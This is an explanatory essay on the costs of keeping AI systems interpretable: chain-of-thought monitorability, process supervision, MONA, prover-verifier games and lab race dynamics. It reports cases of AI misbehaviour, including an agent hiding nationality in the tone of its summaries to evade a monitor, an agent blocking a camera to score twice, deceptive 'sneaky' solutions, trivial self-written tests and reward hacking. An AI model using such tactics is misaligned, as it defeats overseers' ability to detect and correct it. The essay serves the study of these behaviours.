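Suppose the large model uses 8 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 8,000 units. The small model uses 2 units per token but needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well, for a total of 20,000. By Leike's measure, the small model's tax is 150%. If the monitor correctly clears 95% of harmless runs from both models, but catches 50% of misbehaviour in the large model and 80% in the small one, g-mean² rises from 0.48 to 0.76.

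A lab willing to use 20,000 units of compute could instead give them to the large model, which could then write 2,500 tokens. That would make the large model more capable and also easier to monitor, because longer reasoning is generally more monitorable. OpenAI found that the smaller model was still more monitorable at equal compute, but slightly less capable. A lab can therefore gain monitorability by using more compute or by giving up some capability. The small model may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI did not count. Even if it writes twice as fast, its 10,000 tokens take five times as long as the large model's 1,000.

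This result has limitations. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. They also tested capability on the kinds of problem the models had trained on. More importantly, the swap works when the large model runs at low effort. If a lab needs its largest model's full-effort performance, a smaller model may have no setting that matches it.

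The tax could also grow with scale. The mentorship group argues in its proposal that a small model would need far more compute to reach a large model's ability, because it depends on reinforcement learning, which improves models less efficiently than pretraining. The group suggests that some steps, such as recalling a fact, take much less compute inside the network than in writing. If that is right, small models with very long reasoning are a poor way to build a frontier system.

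Follow-up questions take less compute. OpenAI asked models about their answers, for example whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. The models' replies alone helped less than the reasoning behind them. A lab can ask only about the answers it wants to inspect. If it asks one round of questions about 5% of all answers, and each round uses half as much compute as the original answer, inference compute rises by 2.5%.

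### When the price is zero

Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so it might make reasoning more informative as a side effect. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and did not fall much afterwards. Xiong and colleagues studied the same effect in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded only accuracy and format, and varied the training data.

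The table shows how much g-mean² rose above its starting value in the first 300 steps, and how far it then rose above that early peak in the next 500. The figures are averages over both models.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
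| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

A lab already planning to run this training gets more readable reasoning without extra work, at least at first. The size of the gain depends on the data, and in some cases monitorability fell. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science reduced its monitorability on code.

Training on instruction-following data, which requires a model to satisfy explicit constraints, improved monitorability most. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other data, then for another 600 steps on instruction-following data alone. The extra stage raised the highest monitorability Qwen3-4B reached from 0.54 to 0.64, and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. However, it uses additional compute, and the smaller model lost a substantial amount of ability when it trained only on instruction-following data.

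Capability and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied across models and subjects. In one comparison, raising the answer limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a generous limit encourages rambling. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long finished models thought, not the limit during training.

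Models trained on hard problems averaged only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for those trained on easy ones, probably because they rarely found a correct answer to learn from. After training, models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. The free improvement is therefore smallest on the hard work that a lab would want a frontier model to do.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the improvement. Monitorability rose as the models' responses became more predictable and as the models attended more to the prompt. It tended to be lower when the models attended more to their written reasoning while producing the final answer. This makes the improvement less reassuring, because most of these tests work by changing the prompt, and a model could score well by relying heavily on the prompt while its reasoning had little effect on the answer.

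The researchers then altered the conclusion at the end of the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. The results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller model they agreed in mathematics and less consistently elsewhere. A lab that relies on free monitorability should run both tests, because the first alone can't show that the reasoning produced the answer.

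### Pushing more of the reasoning into text

Developers can design models to make their reasoning more readable, rather than relying on training to do so. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes that large models use all their layers only when a token requires it. An easy token doesn't need most of the layers, and a model that runs them anyway can use the spare computation for hidden planning.

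Their design adds a small switch after every fifth layer. At each switch, the model randomly stops or continues, with learned probabilities. If it stops, it predicts the token from the current layer's output. In the first stage of training, the model learns to stop where its prediction is already close to the one the full network would make. In a planned second stage, reinforcement learning would reward it for correct answers and for stopping early, so that it would have to write out any reasoning it no longer has enough layers to do internally.

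The group has completed the first stage on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion weights. They tested five settings on 50 mathematics problems and had GPT-5 grade the reasoning's coherence from 0 to 10.

| Setting | Layers saved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 8.9 |
| Most cautious | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Chosen by the group | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Most aggressive | 22.4% | 1.1 |

A saving of 6.4% is fewer than two layers out of 28, which leaves the model plenty of room for reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Saving about six layers made the written reasoning nearly incoherent. The group hopes that stopping early will eventually make the alignment tax negative, since it also saves computation, but this early version performed noticeably worse while saving little. The group has not yet shown that the text becomes more informative, and acknowledges that a model might settle on an answer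 and then write words that only look like reasoning.

A more direct approach is to reward informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to do this without a monitor, which sets it apart from the mistake Baker and colleagues warned about. The reward measures mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the model's output. Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, which is one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always makes clear which the model will do, and zero if the reasoning is the same either way. The reward never labels any reasoning as bad, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent.

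The researchers added a training stage with this reward to three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, each by a different method. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the same training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the text more relevant to the final answer. These results are encouraging, but repairing deliberate damage may be easier than preventing a loss of monitorability in a frontier training run. Mutual information also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a private code could be just as informative as English. A lab might also need something like DeepSeek's language reward.

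### Models that need text less

All these methods assume that models have a reason to write down their reasoning, and that reason is getting weaker. In December 2026 tests reported by UK AISI, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The limit for the models tested before it was an estimated 6 minutes. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

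Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without text mainly because of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when pretraining gives them lower perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover reviews the evidence and concludes that lower perplexity consistently makes models more capable without written reasoning.

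A lab that refuses a looped design or a reward on the reasoning gives up only one technique. But lower pretraining loss accounts for most of the improvement in new models, so a lab that avoided it would make little progress toward stronger models.

Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning when told to, and got worse with more post-training and longer thinking. By November, it was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. UK AISI found that recent models follow such instructions better than earlier ones, though they still struggle over tens of thousands of words. Its tests measured whether models can control their reasoning on request, not how often they do so in ordinary use. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect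 proxies for monitorability, but concludes that they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Baker and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how the benefit of readable reasoning depends on the share of harmful plans that a model must write out. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful plans that are too complicated to form without writing, and 60% of the rest, which it has to judge from actions alone. If 80% of harmful plans need writing, readable reasoning raises the share caught from 60% to 88%. If only 40% do, the share rises to 74%, which is half the benefit, but a lab that runs a smaller model for longer still pays as much for readable reasoning as before.

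Most reasoning may still be visible despite the 40-minute figure, which comes from self-contained mathematics problems. Agents now do jobs that would take a person a day or more. An eight-hour job is twelve times as long as the hardest of those problems, so an agent still has to keep notes. But deciding to cut a corner in the middle of the job may take only a moment, and the agent might never write that decision down.

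Some people think better behaviour could make up for worse monitoring. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer as they get harder to monitor. In the earlier formula for the remaining risk, *m*(1 − *da*), suppose *m*, the chance of undetected misalignment, falls from 2% to 1%, while *d*, the chance that inspection reveals it, falls from 70% to 30%. If *a* stays at one half, the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.85%. But developers estimate *m* partly by reading what models write during tests, including any sign that they suspect they are being tested, so less informative reasoning also weakens the evidence that models are getting safer.

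*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. When Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, warned against a race into unmonitorability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that report goes to the EU's AI Office. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as perplexity falls, as OpenAI has already done.

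UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A lab that wants to resist the trend can choose a smaller model for its most sensitive work, such as running agents with access to its own code, and let that model write out its reasoning at length. Only those tasks would then need the extra inference compute, and the lab could use its largest model where a missed warning would do less harm.

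## Rewarding steps that people can check

Labs usually train a model by rewarding only its results, even when they can read its reasoning. This is called outcome supervision. Process supervision rewards the steps of the work instead.

One of the problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference between rewarding correct steps and rewarding only a correct final answer. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A correct solution calls the numerator *x*, writes the denominator as 3*x* − 7, gets 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and concludes that *x* is 14. A model that wrote the denominator as 3*x* + 7, got *x* = −14 and then dropped the minus sign would also answer 14.

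Outcome supervision gives both solutions full marks, so training makes both kinds of work more likely. Under process supervision, a person marks each step, and the second solution loses its reward at "3*x* + 7".

With process supervision, someone can give a reason for each rewarded step, such as that it correctly turns "7 less than" into algebra, whereas with outcome supervision the only reason is that the answer matched. Process supervision does not make the finished network any less opaque.

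In exchange, the developer gives up strategies that work but that no overseer would have approved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant, so an expert scoring each move would have scored it poorly. Rewarding results was safe there because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When an agent's job is to make money, however, a profitable strategy that nobody understands could be either brilliant or fraudulent.

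### Marking mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a language model with 70 billion weights. For each version of the model, people checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers. In the versions below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a second network trained to score solutions, called a reward model, helped pick one.

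| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions, then rewarded for steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Rewarded by a model that had learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Out of 100 problems, the first version gives about ten right answers with flawed reasoning, and the third gives about three. Grading only the answers would not reveal this difference. The figures are rough because raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, while counting those that either rater saw would raise it to 22.8%.

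The reward model in the last row was trained only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, yet its scores surprisingly agreed better with human marks for each step than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. If it holds more widely, a lab could get much of the benefit of step marks without paying people to provide them.

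Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more human marking. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. If each mark took 15 seconds, the labelling took more than 3,300 hours, whereas a program can check final answers with almost no human effort.

The researchers trained one reward model on the step marks and another on final answers, and had each choose among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The step-trained model scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying the estimates. A solution with five steps at 0.98 each scores 0.90, but if one of those steps is at 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.09.

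Choosing solutions with the step-trained reward model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over the model trained on final answers grew as there were more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large reward model, instead of people, now marked the steps, and training on these marks gave better results than training on final answers at every amount of data.

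Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. But they used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model trained against a reward model has thousands of chances to find steps that score well but are wrong.

### Step rewards in larger training runs

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and dropped them, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. It also concluded that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same problem with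 a model that scored helpfulness. The system in training learned to exploit the scoring model, and its complex reasoning could get worse.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 chips, so its experience is stronger evidence than a small experiment. But DeepSeek gives reasons for dropping step rewards and no measurements, and it has since returned to judging the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs, and a further check to catch reported faults that don't exist.

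Step rewards have become more attractive for training agents. If an agent fails after 200 actions, a single reward at the end gives almost no information about which action was the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, calls this the field's central technical problem. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average score for a step to the reward for the final result. It cites RLAnything (2026), where this combination consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code.

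A small experiment suggests why developers combine step and outcome rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. A program scored the model's steps by comparing their numbers with those in a reference solution. Rewarding only steps gave 63.7% accuracy, and rewarding only answers gave 53.8%. But when the researchers examined 45 questions more closely, the reasoning was logically well formed in only 22% of cases with step rewards, compared with 40% with outcome rewards. The model trained on step rewards had learned to write long chains of individually plausible steps that contradicted each other. Basing a tenth of the reward on the final answer raised the share of well-formed reasoning to 60%, with 61.1% accuracy. The reasoning percentages are uncertain because they come from only 45 questions, but they show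 that rewarding steps doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

Step rewards can match outcome rewards, and they often help in long tasks. But the source of most new step rewards is a problem for interpretability. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own attention to find the earlier steps that an agent's final response drew on most. Training then rewards those steps if the run went better than average and penalises them if it went worse. This improved results on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and cut the number of interactions by 29.9%. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how similar runs turned out after different actions, and gives the comparison less weight when later events could explain the result.

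These methods reward a step because a run that contained it went well. Nobody has judged whether the step was a good idea, so the methods are closer to outcome supervision, with credit for the outcome assigned to individual steps. A lab that adopts them may get a better agent, but it can no longer give a human reason for each reward.

One way to keep the reasons is to have a program check every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives each check from the type of result the step should return. If a step should return a date, for example, the program can reject a name. There is no learned judge that could be fooled, but a step can still pass the check by returning the wrong date.

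Data labelled only by outcome is also cheaper to collect than human step marks, and adding more of it can improve accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the amount of step-marked data fixed and increased the outcome-labelled data from an equal amount to nine times as much. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%, a gain that a lab using only human step marks would have missed.

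### Solutions that a weaker model can check

People can't grade steps they don't understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

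The game alternates between training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and training the prover to play one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that do. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution correctly repeats that Shawna is three times Aliya's age but then multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes the father 75. The verifier trains on such tricks in the next round, so the prover has to find new ones.

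In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people also had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors when the model had been trained only to get correct answers as they did on the original model's solutions. After the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did from training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final scores at 60% after the game and 80% after training on correctness alone.

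The game also depends on the size gap between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth the size of the original, and solutions were hard for people to follow with a verifier as large as the prover. Training also requires known correct answers, which rules out many of the problems where people most need help.

Prover-verifier games and step rewards are in tension with the advice to leave a model's chain of thought unrewarded, because they too could teach a model to keep objectionable thinking out of the text. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest letting one model reason freely, then training a second to turn the first model's solution into a proof that people can check.

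Kim and Lee built a small version in which they trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

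Separating the two jobs may remove the loss of accuracy, but the translated proof can then show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. That is usually enough for a mathematics problem. But a persuasive case for refusing a mortgage would be little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's system refused the applicant because of their address.

### Rewarding a step for its expected consequences

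MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a way of rewarding steps in longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacks, even ones the overseer can't recognise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the sum of the current reward and all later ones. An agent can therefore learn to do something early on that looks harmless and pays off later. MONA trains each action only on

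(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than by discovering which actions eventually lead to reward.

One of the three tests closely resembles the bank's problem. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

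With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing wrong. The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably but expressed doubts about an English applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

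As a simplified example, suppose a neutral summary leads to the right decision 70% of the time and a slanted one 100%, and neither triggers a penalty. Ordinary training gives the slanted summary a total reward of 1.0 and the neutral one 0.7, so the agent learns to slant. Under MONA, the later decision doesn't add to the summary's reward, so the agent gains nothing by slanting it.

This also eases the conflict with leaving reasoning unrewarded. The agent had a motive to hide nationality because the hidden information led to higher reward later. The penalty may have mattered little, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the agent still hid it.

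In the second test, the model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the specified reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In the third test, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera monitoring the hole so that it could push in a second box and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

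Whether MONA reduces performance depends on how good the reward is. Farquhar and colleagues say it will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". In the coding test, the reward was faulty, so earning less of it was an improvement. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, earning less means performing worse, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn AlphaGo's 37th move. None of the three tests measures how much performance MONA loses on a realistic task with an accurate reward.

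A developer can adjust the trade-off by changing how far ahead the agent plans. In the grid, planning a few steps ahead made up for poor approval, but planning further brought back the camera trick. The developer can also change how the overseer decides what to approve. The strictest overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A looser one approves any action that looks useful for the agent. If the overseer waits to see what happens and bases approval on that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude step rewards calculated from observed results, which *AttnSR* and many other recent methods use.

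MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers, or stop an agent from flattering its overseer. Steps must therefore be small enough for someone to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they preferred closer monitoring. They meant MONA for systems whose reward hacks people can no longer detect.

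### Dividing the work among limited parts

A developer can also apply the idea to the whole system by giving each part a job small enough to check. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried this with prompts alone in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. For example, to find out whether two bands have the same number of members, a model can first ask how many each one has. In "factored decomposition", a fresh copy of the model answers each smaller question without seeing the original question, so a bias in the original is less likely to affect the answers.

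The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that wrote the smaller questions and answers in one continuous text. They used 1,200 questions and a model related to Claude 1.3.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after researchers put mistakes in the reasoning | Accuracy lost to misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
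| Smaller questions, one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Smaller questions, separate copies | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

In the third column, a higher figure means more faithful reasoning. Separate copies did best on both measures of faithfulness. But chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points from 79.7% with no written reasoning, and separate copies kept only a third of that gain. Using one text barely reduced accuracy and made the answers depend much more on the reasoning, though it made the model more vulnerable to misleading cues.

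In 2023, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler proposed a much larger division of labour, which he called the "open agency" model. Some AI systems suggest plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out limited tasks. The parts communicate in messages that people can read, and no part needs the knowledge, memory or permissions to pursue a large plan alone. Carlsmith uses the term "open agency" more broadly.

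Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed "cognitive emulation" the same year. It wanted to build systems that solve problems as people do, through steps a person could follow, and that have limits developers know in advance. Drexler's proposal limits the roles of a system's parts but lets them reason in any way, whereas Conjecture also wanted the reasoning to be humanlike so that the system would fail in familiar ways. This stronger requirement probably gives up more performance, because it excludes methods that work well for a machine but that no person would use.

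### Whether the assembly is safe and competitive

Parts that are safe individually may still be unsafe in combination. For example, each weight in a neural network is harmless on its own, but the network can be dangerous. Similarly, a person who checks each message may find every one reasonable and miss a harmful plan spread across them.

For example, in one variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained only the part that summarised applications and froze the part that made decisions. The approval the summariser received depended on what the frozen part then decided. The summariser learned to steer those decisions by applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though the summaries never mentioned nationality and nobody had trained the decision-maker to discriminate.

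The best reply is to avoid training the parts together on the final result. When the overseer judged the summary by itself, the steering did not appear. Developers can also limit what each part can do and have someone read the whole exchange. These measures address cooperation that the parts learn through training. They work less well when the parts are capable enough to figure out how to cooperate on their own, particularly if they are all copies of the same model.

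The other objection is that one model trained end to end will outcompete the assembly. End-to-end training can use any connection between the parts that improves the result, including those the safe design forbids. There are early signs of this. Separate copies lost 4.2 points in the 2023 experiment, and adding outcome data to step marks improved results.

Defenders can point out that much of today's AI work already has this form. Developers build agents to write plans, call tools and pass text to other agents because it is convenient. A lab can also replace one part with a better model without redesigning the rest, so the system can improve as models do. But the messages between the parts will reveal less as models get better at reasoning without text. To keep the system readable, the lab would have to go on using weaker parts or giving them smaller jobs.

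## Deciding whether a lab should accept the penalty

A lab that keeps its system readable by using weaker parts may fall behind rivals that don't. The earlier inequality compared the harm an interpretable model avoids with the value of the capability it gives up. It left out the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead and does more harm than the interpretable model prevents.

### Adding rivals to the sum

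Let *R*₀ be the probability that the lab's ordinary model causes a catastrophe, *R*₁ the same probability for its interpretable model, and *r* the probability for the rival's model. Let *q* be the probability that the penalty costs the lab its lead. With *H* for the harm and *C* for the value of the lost capability, the lab should accept the penalty if

(*R*₀ − *R*₁) × *H* > *C* + *q* × (*r* − *R*₁) × *H*.

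The last term is the harm added when the rival's model replaces the lab's interpretable one. The formula assumes that only the leading model can cause a catastrophe, and that the lab would have kept its lead without the penalty.

In the earlier example, inspection reduced the risk from 1.7% to 1.3%. Suppose the rival's risk is 5%, accepting the penalty gives the lab a 5% chance of losing its lead, and the lost capability is worth 0.1% of *H*. The lab avoids expected harm equal to 0.40% of *H* and gives up about 0.29%, so it should accept the penalty, but the margin is small. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

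| Change | Harm avoided (% of *H*) | Lost value plus added rival harm (% of *H*) | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Chance of losing the lead is 20% | 0.40 | 0.84 | No |
| Rival's risk is 1.7% | 0.40 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Post-hoc tools already find 60% of misalignment, not 30% | 0.10 | 0.29 | No |
| Somebody acts on a warning 10% of the time, not 50% | 0.08 | 0.26 | No |
| All the risks are five times as high | 2.00 | 1.03 | Yes |

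Whether a lab should accept the penalty depends mostly on how secure its lead is and how much the interpretable method improves on existing inspection. If the other numbers stay the same, the lab should refuse once the chance of losing its lead exceeds about 8%.

The overall level of danger matters less than one might expect. If every model were five times as risky, accepting the penalty would avoid five times as much harm, but the added harm from the rival would also be five times as large. Two people who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can still disagree about accepting the penalty if only one of them thinks the lab's lead is fragile.

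The rival's risk is also easy to misjudge. Staff at each lab probably think rival labs are more reckless than their own, so each lab can use the formula to justify skipping the precaution. If the rival is in fact about as careful as the lab, losing the lead adds little harm.

### How large a penalty a lead can cover

A lab with a six-month lead can accept a twofold compute penalty and stay ahead, because the loss takes roughly three to five months to make up. A tenfold penalty would put it behind, since that takes 10 to 15 months. More generally, if better algorithms and more computation together multiply a lab's effective compute by *g* each year, a lab with a lead of *L* months can accept a penalty of up to *g*^(*L*/12) without falling behind.

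| Lead | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | Computation also grows 2.6 times a year | Same, but algorithms improve 36-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 9.7 times |
| 12 months | 6 times | 16 times | 94 times |

Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more compute, so at the fastest rate a six-month lead almost offsets a tenfold penalty. But faster progress may also shorten the lead, because rivals can use many of the same improvements.

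Labs don't know their lead exactly, either. Suppose a lab thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months. The average is six months, but a three-month delay has a 25% chance of using up the whole lead. That is well above the 8% limit in the worked example, so this lab should refuse even a twofold penalty unless it thinks its rivals are fairly careful.

A lab can also lose customers even if it stays ahead in capability. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a cheaper one. He notes that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though the products also differed in other ways.

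An inference penalty adds compute to every answer, whereas a lab incurs a training penalty once per model and can spread it over billions of answers. A lab could therefore accept a twofold training penalty in a market where a 10% inference penalty would be too much.

### How rivalry erodes caution

Even a lab with the resources to take a precaution may skip it because its rivals might skip it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

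A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it wins one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

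*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to zero and 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows them all.

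A less efficient interpretable method works like a precaution in this model, because it lowers the score of the team that adopts it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where teams gain little by taking risks. Reducing an interpretable method's penalty from tenfold to twofold would do that, because a rival would gain much less by skipping the method.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, while real labs release new AI models every few months and can respond to each other. It also assumes that precautions never improve the product, but rewarding checked reasoning steps made AI models more accurate at mathematics. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a later model in which competitors split their spending between safety and performance, so the price of compute also affects how much safety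 they buy.

### When to spend the lead

A lab that uses up its lead on one model has none left for the next, so it has to decide which models most need to be interpretable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* lets the necessary investment in safety vary with capability, instead of treating it as a one-off amount or a constant share of resources. Cotton-Barratt thinks the necessary investment will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

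Cotton-Barratt reasons that systems around human level have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because the labs running them still hold most of the power. Once AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers (many of them AIs) will probably have worked out how to build it safely. In between, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. He also thinks AI could improve coordination between labs or countries, which would help them accept a high tax if the improvement came before the peak. He says he isn't very confident in this picture.

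If he is right, a lab shouldn't use up its whole lead on making an ordinary chatbot readable. But it can't leave interpretable methods until the peak, because someone has to develop them before then and find out whether their penalties grow with scale. If they grow, the penalty would be largest just when the lab needed the method most.

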